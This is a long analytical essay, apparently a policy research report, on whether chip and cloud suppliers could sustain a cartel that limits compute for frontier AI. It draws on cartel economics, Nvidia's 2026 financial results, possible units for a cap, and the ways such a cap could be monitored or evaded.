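Economists disagree about whether booms or slumps put more strain on a cartel. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) argue that the temptation to cheat is often greatest when demand is high, because a firm that cheats profits during the boom but is punished later, when demand is more normal.

In the four-firm example with a discount factor of 0.7, a defector gains 225 this year and then loses 144 a year, a loss worth 336 today, so the firms keep to their quotas. If the number of customers doubles for one year only, the gain from cheating rises to 450 and the cartel breaks. Its members could save it by producing more during the boom and accepting a lower price, which reduces the gain from cheating. Rotemberg and Saloner find this pattern in American railways in the 1880s, the car industry in the 1950s and cement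 prices.

Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991), in *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, agree that the gain from cheating peaks in a boom, but they also consider expected future demand. If the number of customers in the example doubles permanently, the future loss from cheating also doubles, to 672, and the cartel survives. If firms expect demand to halve from next year, the loss falls to 168 and cheating pays immediately, even though this year's sales are normal. Haltiwanger and Harrington conclude that firms find it hardest to collude in recessions, when a price war would cost them relatively little.

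Neither theory has clear support in the data. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* finds little sign of price wars in concentrated American industries in either booms or recessions. Unpredictable demand seems to threaten cartels more than the ordinary business cycle does. Levenstein and Suslow review evidence that cartels were more likely to fail when demand deviated from its trend. A study of British industries found that collusion was most common where growth was moderate. Growth makes future profits more valuable, but very fast growth also brings uncertainty and attracts new competitors.

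Demand for AI chips is growing very fast, so suppliers that expect this to continue have a lot to lose from a price war. But a supplier that expects the boom to end soon has an incentive to sell as much as it can before then.

### Unequal firms, large orders and newcomers

The basic example assumes that every firm can produce as much as it likes. If none of the four could make more than 16 units, a defector would earn 544 instead of 625, and the threshold would fall from 0.61 to 0.5. Tight capacity can therefore help a cartel hold together if it limits every member.

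Unequal capacity can destroy a cartel. Suppose one firm can make 25 units and the other three only 10 each. If the large firm defects, it can earn 625 every year, because its rivals have no spare capacity with which to punish it. No discount factor is high enough to make it accept a quota of 10. The others would have to offer it nearly 16 of the cartel's 40 units, which they might well resent.

A large member with low costs can also help hold a cartel together. It can act as a swing producer, cutting its own output when others overproduce, or threaten to flood the market if they continue. Levenstein and Suslow report arguments on both sides of whether large members help, including the worry that small firms cannot discipline a much larger one.

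Most chip designers share TSMC's capacity. A designer that wanted to exceed its quota would need more wafers and packaging, and so would any rival that wanted to retaliate by producing more. Both cheating and retaliation would therefore be slow, unless TSMC favored one of them.

Small members are often more tempted to cheat. In the price-setting model of Ivaldi and colleagues, a firm with market share s keeps to the agreement only if its discount factor is at least 1 − s. With the 2026 shares of high-bandwidth memory, the minimum is 0.50 for SK Hynix, 0.67 for Samsung and 0.82 for Micron. The danger is smaller than these figures imply, because Micron could not suddenly supply the whole market. Ivaldi and colleagues also caution that unequal shares usually reflect differences in cost or quality, which are a more serious obstacle to collusion. The European Commission seems to agree that symmetry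 matters. *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2007) found that, in its merger decisions, the Commission mostly expected tacit collusion in markets with two firms of similar size.

Large, infrequent orders make cheating more attractive because each contract is worth more and rivals must wait longer to retaliate. Suppose four sellers bid for contracts, and the lowest bidder wins the whole contract. A cartel can then hold only if the firms' discount factor from one contract to the next is at least 0.75. Firms with an annual discount factor of 0.9 can sustain a cartel if a contract comes up every year. If one comes up every three years, the discount factor between contracts is 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the cartel fails.

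American makers of electrical equipment ran into this difficulty in the 1950s, according to Levenstein and Suslow. For switchgear, which customers ordered often and in small amounts, they used a "phases of the moon" formula that chose a new winning bidder every two weeks. A single order for turbine generators could provide a year's sales, so a formula wouldn't work and the firms had to keep talking to one another. Compute contracts, such as Anthropic's deal for Google's TPU capacity, look more like the turbine orders, since a supplier that lost one might wait years for another.

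The prospect of new competitors can weaken a cartel before any arrive. As Ivaldi and colleagues explain, it does not change what a firm gains by cheating today, but it reduces what the firm stands to lose, because profits may soon fall anyway. In the four-firm example with a discount factor of 0.9, suppose newcomers have a one-in-three chance each year of pushing profits down to the competitive level. The effective discount factor is then 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, which is just too low for the cartel to hold.

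Vasconcelos shows in *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets* that when a market is growing, the expectation that a new firm will enter may completely undermine a cartel, even if the firms could collude successfully once the newcomer had joined them. Before the newcomer arrives, cartel members can have more reason to cheat and set off a price war, presumably because low prices delay its entry.

### How long real cartels have lasted

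Despite the temptation to cheat, cartels last an average of 3.7 to 10 years in the large samples that Levenstein and Suslow compare. The longest average is for Japanese export cartels, which the state actively supported. The shortest is for international cartels between the world wars, partly because the researcher went by the event that actually ended or reshaped each agreement rather than its formal dates.

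Cartels vary widely in how long they last. Among 42 international cartels that American or European authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, the mean duration was about 5.4 years, with a standard deviation of 4.7. Many lasted only one year, and about twice as many lasted four to six. The makers of aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, fixed prices only from January to November 1990, because one major producer refused to cooperate. The cartel in sorbates, a group of food preservatives, ran from 1979 to 1997. Levenstein and Suslow also gathered case studies of 19 industries, including the De Beers diamond cartel, which went a hundred years without a breakdown. The mean duration in these case studies is 14 years, but the median is only six.

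Prosecutors supplied many of the cases behind these numbers, so cartels that nobody caught are missing, and historians tend to choose industries with good records or an interesting story. Some cartels also formally existed for years without much effect on prices. Levenstein and Suslow leave out state-run cartels such as OPEC, whose members have political as well as commercial aims.

Secret cheating ended only three of the 50 cartel episodes in the case studies. New competitors ended just over a third, disputes over how to share the market or the profits about a quarter, the outbreak of the world wars 15%, and legal action a little over 10%. Conflict between members was a more common cause in the larger samples, where it ended between 24% and 59% of cartels, but those figures combine cheating with open disagreement. Entry or substitute products ended between 16% and 41%.

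Disagreements usually arise when the market changes and the old quotas no longer suit every member. Samsung's rapid gains in high-bandwidth memory, for example, could easily have caused such a dispute. The basic model leaves out these disputes because it assumes that the firms and the market never change.

Successful cartels put a lot of effort into handling change. In the citric acid cartel, senior executives nicknamed "the masters" set the overall terms, and "sherpas" ran the agreement day to day and exchanged monthly sales figures. A company that sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid the following year from one that had sold less. This let members correct an imbalance without a price war, whether or not anyone had cheated.

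*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand varied were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. It concludes that "cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels". This suggests that price wars are a poor way to run a real cartel, though it does not refute the theory that the threat of punishment should be enough to deter cheating. The study also found that changes in individual firms' discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, but that market interest rates did not. A compute cartel would therefore have to worry about a member in financial trouble even if the others were very patient.

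The evidence on the number of members is harder to reconcile with the theory. In Richard Posner's American sample, 52% of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of larger ones. Levenstein and Suslow point out that trade associations usually organised the larger cartels, which may also have been easier for prosecutors to catch. A good organisation evidently helps a cartel more than having few members does, but competitors cannot easily build one if the law forbids them to discuss quotas.

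### How compute supply compares

The small number of compute suppliers and the high barriers to entry would help a cartel hold together, at least for the first few years, but most of the conditions that concern customers and demand would work against it. Entry by new firms and renegotiation have ended more of the well-documented cartels than secret cheating has, so rapid changes in suppliers' market shares are probably a greater danger than the small number of buyers.

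| Condition that helps a cartel | Compute supply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Few members | Three makers of high-bandwidth memory; at least four accelerator designers; about ten cloud companies | Good for memory, fair for accelerators, poor for cloud |
| Members of similar size, with stable shares | Nvidia has about 60% of accelerators; Samsung's share of high-bandwidth memory rose from 15% to 33% in a year | Poor |
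| Patient members | Future profits are large if AI spending keeps growing, but a feared crash would encourage firms to sell now | Uncertain |
| Visible cheating | Chips are countable, but suppliers negotiate large contracts privately | Mixed |
| Many small buyers | A few laboratories and cloud companies dominate, and several commission their own chips | Poor |
| Small, frequent orders | Some contracts cover several gigawatts or tens of billions of dollars | Poor |
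| Steady, predictable demand | The computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled in one quarter | Poor |
| Little spare capacity for cheating, but enough for retaliation | Shortages at TSMC slow both down | Mixed |
| Slow entry | More than ten years for advanced lithography, but perhaps two or three for Samsung and Intel to expand advanced packaging | Good at first, then weaker |
| Freedom to share data and compensate members | Rivals would need legal permission | Poor |

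## Would holding back pay the suppliers?

If a cartel's most profitable output of compute were small enough, the suppliers might slow frontier AI even if they didn't care about safety.

Economists have noticed a similar coincidence in natural resources. Robert Solow (1974) called the monopolist the conservationist's friend in *La economía de los recursos o los recursos de la economía*, the Spanish edition of a lecture first published in the American Economic Review. A mine owner with no competitors charges higher prices and sells less ore each year than competing owners would, which leaves more in the ground.

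Stiglitz (1976), in *Monopoly and the Rate of Extraction of Exhaustible Resources*, showed that this holds only under certain conditions. They concern the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases change when the price rises by 1%. A monopolist that sells one more unit has to accept a slightly lower price on all its units, so the sale adds only

marginal revenue = price × (1 − 1/e)

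where e is the elasticity without its minus sign. If e is 2 this year and 4 next year, marginal revenue is half the price this year and three-quarters of it next year, so the monopolist gains by postponing sales. If e never changes and the ore costs nothing to extract, a monopolist empties the mine exactly as fast as competing owners would. If demand becomes less elastic over time, the monopolist empties it faster.

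Chips also differ from ore in that suppliers have little reason to save them for the future. A factory that stands idle this year cannot make up the lost output later, and an unsold accelerator loses value as newer designs appear. But suppliers may still prefer a high price to a large volume.

In the four-firm example, competing firms sell 64 units in total and earn 256 each. A cartel that maximises profit sells 40, and its members earn 400 each. Firms earn more than 256 each at any total between 16 and 64, so a cartel could cut output by almost three-quarters and still leave every member better off than with no agreement.

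### When safety calls for a deeper cut

Suppose safety requires a cap of 20 units, half the cartel's most profitable output. The price rises to 80, the firms earn 60 on each unit, and their joint profit is 1,200. That is a quarter less than an ordinary cartel would earn, but 17% more than the firms would earn by competing.

Cheating becomes much more attractive, though. Each firm now has a quota of 5, so a defector competes with only 15 units from the other three. It does best by selling 32.5 units, more than six times its quota, and earns 1,056 instead of 300. The stability condition then gives

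(1,056 − 300)/(1,056 − 256) ≈ 0.95

compared with about 0.61 for the ordinary cartel. Firms with an annual discount factor of 0.9 would have to discover and punish cheating within about six months, when an ordinary cartel could take nearly five years.

| Total output | Price | Profit per firm | Defector's profit | Minimum discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (most profitable) | 60 | 400 | 625 | 0.61 |
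| 30 | 70 | 375 | 827 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 80 | 300 | 1,056 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 84 | 256 | 1,156 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 88 | 204 | 1,260 | none is high enough |

With a cap of 16, each firm earns 256, the same as it would earn if the cartel collapsed. With a lower cap, the members would earn more without the agreement, so the threat of ending it cannot deter anyone from breaking it.

In principle, the harsher threat in the carrot-and-stick strategy could enforce even a cap of 12, because a defector would face heavy losses and not just ordinary competition. But all four firms would be spending money to enforce an agreement that made each of them poorer. Any of them could propose a looser cap, and the others would have good commercial reasons to accept.

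### Who would buy less?

A cartel that simply raised the price of compute might also restrain the wrong customers. Suppose the price goes up by 50%, the elasticity of demand is −0.3 for frontier laboratories and −1.2 for everyone else, and both stay constant. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Purchases change by a factor of 1.5 raised to the power of the elasticity:

Frontier laboratories: 1.5^(−0.3) ≈ 0.89, a cut of about 11%

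Other buyers: 1.5^(−1.2) ≈ 0.61, a cut of about 39%

If the laboratories bought 40% of the world's new compute before the price increase, total sales would fall by 28%, but the suppliers' revenue would rise by 8%, so the cartel would succeed financially. The laboratories would buy 11% less compute, but their share of the total would rise to 49%. If their purchases had otherwise been growing by 75% a year, the cut would set them back by less than three months.

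The suppliers would have to raise the price tenfold to halve the laboratories' purchases through price alone. Other buyers would then buy only a sixteenth as much as before.

The memory shortage suggests that price-sensitive buyers may drop out first. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* attributes slower sales of consumer PCs to high memory and system prices, in a quarter when the company's data-centre revenue grew by 117% from a year earlier. This is only weak evidence about who would stop buying accelerators, because PC buyers are not AI start-ups or university groups.

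Frontier laboratories may also be more sensitive to price than the example assumes. If a laboratory already spends all the money it can raise, its elasticity is −1, and a 50% price rise cuts its purchases by a third. Nvidia says many AI clouds and model makers are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit can support, which suggests that money constrains some of them. But a credit shortage affects a small laboratory more than it affects Google.

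Suppliers could avoid the problem by restricting the laboratories directly, but they would then turn away the customers willing to pay the most. An ordinary cartel would sell to those customers at a higher price.

### What Nvidia would give up

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, was 74.8%. About 93% of sales came from data centres (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

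| Three months ending | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating income | Supply commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2026 | $81.6 billion | 74.9% | $53.5 billion | $119 billion |
| 26 July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 75.0% | $63.7 billion | $279 billion |
| 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | $77.5 billion | $390 billion |

In the four-firm example, competing firms have a margin of 44% and the cartel has 67%. Nvidia's margin is already higher than both, without a cartel. A gross margin leaves out the cost of research, so it doesn't show that Nvidia charges a monopoly price. But a firm that already sells its products for four times what they cost to make probably has less to gain from a cartel than the firms in the example.

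High margins also make lost sales expensive. If a supplier has a gross margin of m and cuts its sales by a share x, it keeps the same gross profit only if its price rises by

m × x/(1 − x)

Nvidia would break even on a 10% cut in sales if its price rose by about 8%, but halving sales would require a 75% price rise. A supplier with a 20% margin could halve its sales and break even with a price rise of only 20%.

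If Nvidia halved its data-centre sales for three months without raising prices, it would lose about $54 billion in revenue and $40 billion in gross profit. Its operating income would fall from $77.5 billion to about $37 billion. If it stopped those sales altogether, it would lose about $80 billion in gross profit and make a small operating loss. Both estimates assume that data-centre products earn the company's average margin and that Nvidia avoids the cost of anything it does not sell.

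The second assumption is optimistic because Nvidia has committed to buying huge quantities of parts and manufacturing capacity. Its supply commitments more than tripled in six months, and Nvidia attributes the $160 billion increase between April and July mainly to memory. The October total of $390 billion (also reported in EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return*, 2026) equals more than three years of its production costs at the latest quarter's rate. If Nvidia sold fewer chips, it would have to store these parts, renegotiate the contracts or pay for components it could not use.

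Most of these bills come due soon, with $267 billion of July's $279 billion due before the end of January 2029. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, has said some agreements run to the end of the decade. Nvidia plans to follow with Vera Rubin Ultra chips in 2027 and Feynman chips in 2028. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that Nvidia's total commitments, including its other promises to suppliers and customers, come to $540 billion.

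Some of those promises depend on the growth of Nvidia's customers. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations connected with a data-centre campus in Ohio, where OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity for 20 years. Nvidia expects each generation of chips at the site to bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. The guarantees start in phases and shrink as OpenAI pays its leases. If a limit on compute left OpenAI unable to pay, Nvidia would lose chip sales and might have to cover the leases.

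Nvidia would lose a lot even if it only stopped growing. It expects revenue of about $130 billion this quarter, which would bring the fiscal year to about $424 billion. In November it raised its growth forecast for the following year from 70% to 75% (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). Holding revenue flat that year would cost it about $318 billion in sales and $238 billion in gross profit. Investors evidently welcome the growth, since the shares rose by more than 4% in late trading after Nvidia announced its results and the new forecast.

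### A cheaper kind of restraint

These losses would be much smaller if Nvidia restricted only its largest frontier customers and sold the chips to other buyers. Kress said on 1 December that demand still exceeded supply. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reports that in August Nvidia said demand was growing by 100%, while it then expected revenue to grow by 70%. If demand doubles while supply grows by 75%, at least an eighth of the demand will go unmet. In principle, Nvidia could leave that eighth unmet entirely at frontier laboratories without losing any sales.

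In a shortage, Nvidia has to turn some orders away anyway, so refusing a laboratory would have an immediate cost close to zero if another customer was waiting for the same chips. SiliconANGLE puts Nvidia's revenue opportunity from one gigawatt of data-centre capacity at about $40 billion with the Vera Rubin chips. Turning down an order of that size would cost Nvidia about $30 billion in gross profit if no one else would buy the chips.

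Nvidia would still risk losing the laboratory's future orders to Google or AMD, which would matter once the shortage ended. The other customer might also rent the chips to the laboratory Nvidia had refused. Sales for frontier training alone are hard to estimate because, as Blackwood notes, Nvidia does not report training and inference (the running of finished models) separately.

The memory makers could limit the number of accelerators at a much lower cost than Nvidia could. Bernstein's estimates of their HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 imply that halving HBM shipments for three months would cost Samsung about $4.4 billion in sales and SK Hynix about $3.8 billion. If Micron still had about 18% of the market, the three firms together would lose roughly $10 billion, less than a fifth of what Nvidia would lose from the same cut. They could also use some of the spare capacity to make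 ordinary memory, which is currently expensive.

But memory makers have their own reasons to keep selling. SK Hynix kept 47% of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter of 2025, and memory has become scarcer since then. Nvidia has also committed to years of purchases from the industry, and a firm that broke such a contract might owe Nvidia damages. TSMC, which could restrict every major chip designer, has a lot to lose too. It reported revenue of $33.1 billion and a gross margin of 59.5% in the same quarter, so if it had sold half as much, it would have needed prices about 60% higher to earn the same gross profit.

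### What Jensen Huang wants

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has at times sounded open to restraint, at least by other companies. Dina (2026) recalls in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang advised companies to pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Huang also declined to call fears about AI a hoax, though he considered apocalyptic predictions unscientific.

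In September he took a harder line. According to *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026), he suggested that the alarm over AI-driven cyberattacks also serves as a sales pitch. On 18 September, CBS News (2026) published an interview in which he called for AI to be developed "as fast as we can", despite warnings from the heads of the laboratories. He put the chance that AI would end the world by 2030 at zero.

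Five days later, Huang explained his position at more length to the journalist Ezra Klein. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told laboratories not to release products that were not ready. If they really had no way to contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". But he rejected the laboratories' claim that competition prevents any one of them from slowing down alone, and criticised their requests for relief from antitrust or product-liability law.

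These statements are more consistent than they look. Huang thinks each laboratory should answer for its own safety, and he sees no need for the industry to slow down together. He supports outside auditors and predicts that laboratories will shift much of their effort from building capabilities to checking them, and that the compute used for evaluation will grow, perhaps tenfold. That shift would make AI development more careful and also increase chip sales.

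Nvidia's plans do not seem to depend on Huang alone. He resigned on 12 November over his personal conduct, and the company announced his return on 23 November. In between, Kress ran Nvidia as interim chief executive, told investors that its ambition would not change, and raised the growth forecast.

### Reasons to agree anyway

A supplier might accept lower profits if it feared being sued over a disaster. Huang told Klein that companies shipping unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability, but he was talking about the laboratories. Under American law, the maker of a sound component is generally not liable for defects in the finished product unless it played a substantial part in the design. A chip maker that inspected its customers' models and decided which could go ahead might therefore increase its own legal risk.

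The threat would also have to be very large to outweigh the profits Nvidia would give up. If halving data-centre sales for three months costs $40 billion and removes a 1% chance of a lawsuit, the lawsuit would have to cost $4 trillion for Nvidia to break even. No company can pay more than it owns, so shareholders do not bear the full cost of the worst disasters.

Fear of a catastrophe that would destroy the company is a stronger motive. Suppose Nvidia's operating income stayed at its latest rate of about $310 billion a year. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, its present and future income would be worth about $3.1 trillion. Three months of halved sales would cost 1.3% of that. Even owners who cared only about money should accept that loss if it reduced the chance of immediate ruin by more than 1.3 percentage points. Executives and shareholders presumably also value their lives and their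 families, so a much smaller reduction in the risk of a deadly catastrophe could persuade them.

But the suppliers would have to believe the risk is real, and Huang says it is zero. They would also have to believe that their restraint would reduce it. Even then, each firm would prefer to let its rivals bear the cost of holding back.

Fear of AI can even weaken a pact. Suppose a firm has a discount factor of 0.96, which makes it just patient enough to keep to the cap of 20 in the four-firm example. If it comes to believe that AI has a 10% chance each year of ending its business whatever the suppliers do, its effective discount factor falls to 0.96 × 0.9, or about 0.86, and it does better by selling as much as it can while the business lasts.

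Suppliers might also limit themselves to prevent a harsher law. If a voluntary limit cost Nvidia $8 billion a quarter and a government limit would cost it $40 billion, the voluntary one would be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of the law by at least 20 percentage points. Amodei's proposals have so little political support that the chance of such a law may already be below 20%.

A supplier that wanted restraint might prefer legal limits, because they would bind its rivals too. Nvidia's experience in China suggests that it can tolerate government limits while other customers are waiting to buy. In the quarter to July 2026, its total data-centre revenue more than doubled, although Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1% of it. Nvidia's forecasts assume no data-centre compute sales in China.

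## What would be capped, and could cheating be seen?

Oil producers can set quotas in barrels a day because they want to make oil scarce, regardless of who goes without. Compute suppliers trying to restrain frontier training would have to limit one of their product's many uses. The same accelerators can train a model one month and serve its users the next, and shipping records don't show which they will do.

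### How much compute does a frontier run take?

Final training runs use very little of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. About half of OpenAI's compute that year went to research and development and half to serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final training runs at about $500 million of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Experiments, synthetic data and other research took the rest. Multiplying the three shares gives

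(10% to 15%) × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5% to 0.75%

OpenAI's final training runs probably used less than 1% of the world's compute. This figure is rough because it combines data from two different years and uses spending as a measure of computation. Final runs also keep chips busier than experiments do, so their true share may be somewhat higher.

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run that Epoch AI has publicly estimated, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would take about 72 days on 200,000 Nvidia H100s if each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide at the end of 2025 could have done it in less than a day. Even if suppliers had shrunk that stock by 90%, the remaining chips would have been enough for eight such projects at once. A general quota therefore cannot stop frontier training unless suppliers also control who gets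 the chips.

### Four ways to write the limit

| Unit | Who could measure it | What it misses | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped | Chip designers, TSMC and memory makers | Who ends up with the chips and what they run | TSMC, or the three makers of high-bandwidth memory together |
| Size of a cluster | Data-centre owners and sellers of networking equipment | Longer runs, and runs spread over several clusters | Cloud companies, or chip designers that limit the connections between chips |
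| Electrical power | Utilities, and outsiders with satellite images | More efficient chips, and what the chips run | Data-centre owners, since most utilities must serve every customer |
| FLOP per training run | The laboratory, and approximately its cloud company | Experiments, better methods, and runs split into parts | Cloud companies |

Chips are easy to count, but a quota would have to account for improvements in them. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Members could weight each chip by its computing power, though they would probably argue about the weights. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A chip designer whose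 chips scored badly on the agreed measure but ran agents well could sell more useful capacity than its quota suggested.

A limit on shipments also wouldn't affect chips already sold. The world's stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, which implies sales of about 13 million. If suppliers had held sales at that level in 2026, the stock would still have grown by two-thirds that year.

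A cap on cluster size would limit how many chips can work together. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to impose one. Data centres could use slow cables or physically separate groups of chips, or designers could build the limit into the chips. One threshold the paper mentions is 10^20 operations a second, roughly the theoretical top speed of 100,000 H100s. At 40% of that speed, a cluster of this size could repeat Grok 4's training in about five months, so such a cap would delay a large training run but not prevent it.

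One advantage of capping power is that outsiders can check it without a supplier's cooperation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database built from satellite images, permits and other public sources. In late 2025 the database covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide, and it has grown since. Cartel members would also get some warning of a new site. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the large data centres in the database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build.

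But chips keep getting more efficient. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power quadrupled. At that rate, a laboratory with a fixed power supply could still increase its computing power by about a third each year. Nor can anyone tell from an electricity meter whether the power is being used to train models or to serve users.

FLOP per training run is the closest measure of what a safety cap is meant to limit, but outsiders often have to guess it. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, suggests about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a model that is "probably Mythos 5" from Anthropic, more than twice the figure for Grok 4. Suppliers would also have to define a run, because a developer may train a base model once and then improve it for months, or train one model on the output of another.

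The size of a run is also an imperfect guide to what the model can do. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A fixed threshold would also soon catch many more models. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP. If the trend continues, about 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Suppliers would have to police more and more customers or keep renegotiating the threshold.

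The units that suppliers can count most easily are generally the least relevant to frontier training. The most practical compromise is probably to limit the total compute that each named laboratory may receive, with cloud records as a check. The laboratory could still choose which uses of compute to cut. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. With half that many, it could still have used 200,000 for a frontier run by serving fewer users or doing fewer experiments.

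### What suppliers can observe

Chip designers know what they ship and who pays for it, but they may lose track of the chips long before anyone switches them on. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million were operating, assuming installation takes one or two quarters. The other 4 to 8 million were presumably in transit, in storage or waiting for a finished building. Diverting at most 5% of them would have been enough to equip a frontier project.

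Cloud companies can see much more. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how they could act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. They already collect data for billing and for managing their machines, and the paper says they could probably use it to verify a large customer's identity, distinguish large-scale training from inference and estimate how much compute a job has used.

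For example, a company that rents out 100,000 H100s for 60 days knows that the customer performed at most about 5 × 10^26 operations. The customer probably achieved 30% to 50% of that, so the company could estimate the size of the run to within a factor of two without reading any code. It could not tell what data the customer used or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. To learn that, it would need access to the customer's code and data, or new "confidential computing" techniques that let a customer prove such facts without revealing the rest.

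Cloud companies could also slow down a suspicious job, stop it or close the customer's account. Heim and colleagues point out that these companies could write safety conditions into their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a law.

A laboratory could try to evade these checks by renting half its chips from Amazon and half from Google, so that each company saw a run below the limit. To prevent this, cloud companies would have to report usage in the same format and combine their records. Laboratories would surely object, because their suppliers would be sharing information about their research plans, and some of those suppliers also compete with them.

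Laboratories with their own data centres are much harder to monitor. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so their cloud companies can see how much they are running. Google, Meta and SpaceX can train models on their own machines, with no separate supplier to keep records. Outsiders know little about how much compute such companies have. Epoch AI's explorer estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1.0 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The difference between those two figures would be enough for seven projects of 200,000 H100-equivalents each.

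It is also hard to say which of Google's chips should count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* acknowledges that DeepMind's frontier work can't be cleanly separated from its support for Google's ordinary business. Heim and colleagues want oversight to cover such internal use, but a private pact would have to rely on Google's own figures or on auditors that Google agreed to admit. The cap would therefore be easier to enforce against OpenAI and Anthropic than against Google, one of the suppliers that had agreed to it.

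### Resale, smuggling and scattered training

Export controls have already shown how chips can escape a limit. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and blamed a complicated supply chain, saying the leak came from "our customers' customers' customer" (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026).

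Huang also described Nvidia's inspection of its shipments to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based technology company whose computers often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months. Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed did not want it to look inside every box, and Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating.

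Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's compute but about 3% of world sales. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

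A customer can also evade a limit on deliveries by using chips remotely. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that Chinese developers use American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* finds that most of China's compute comes from domestic companies and the cloud, and a smaller share from smuggled chips.

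This much leaked despite the threat of prosecution, which suppliers in a private pact could not make. But suppliers in a pact aimed at American laboratories would have fewer and more conspicuous buyers to watch. If OpenAI acquired 200,000 accelerators through a reseller, it would still need a site for them, about 400 megawatts of power, and hundreds of people who kept quiet.

A laboratory could hide training more easily by spreading the same chips over ten sites. Each site would need only about 40 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary data centre. Until recently, slow connections between sites made this unattractive, but Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research from Google DeepMind that achieved similar results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed between chips. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also warn that AI projects may become less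 visible than they are now, when frontier training takes many thousands of chips.

### Could members punish a cheat?

Punishing a breach with a price war, as in Green and Porter's model, requires extra output, and compute suppliers have little to add. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than supply capacity. A data centre that a cloud company started building in response to a breach would probably take more than a year to open. An ordinary cartel of patient firms could tolerate that delay, but the safety cap of 20 units in the four-firm example would probably not survive it.

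Overproduction would also be slow, and rivals might notice a designer's extra orders before it sold the chips. But a supplier could break a cap on frontier laboratories by redirecting chips from permitted customers to a laboratory that offered more money, which would require no extra production.

If one supplier cheated, the others could respond quickly by selling to the laboratories again. In a shortage, that would hardly hurt the cheat, which could still sell everything it made. Cheating would be less tempting than in the example, because the cheat would gain only the extra amount the laboratory was willing to pay, but one breach could still end the cap for everyone.

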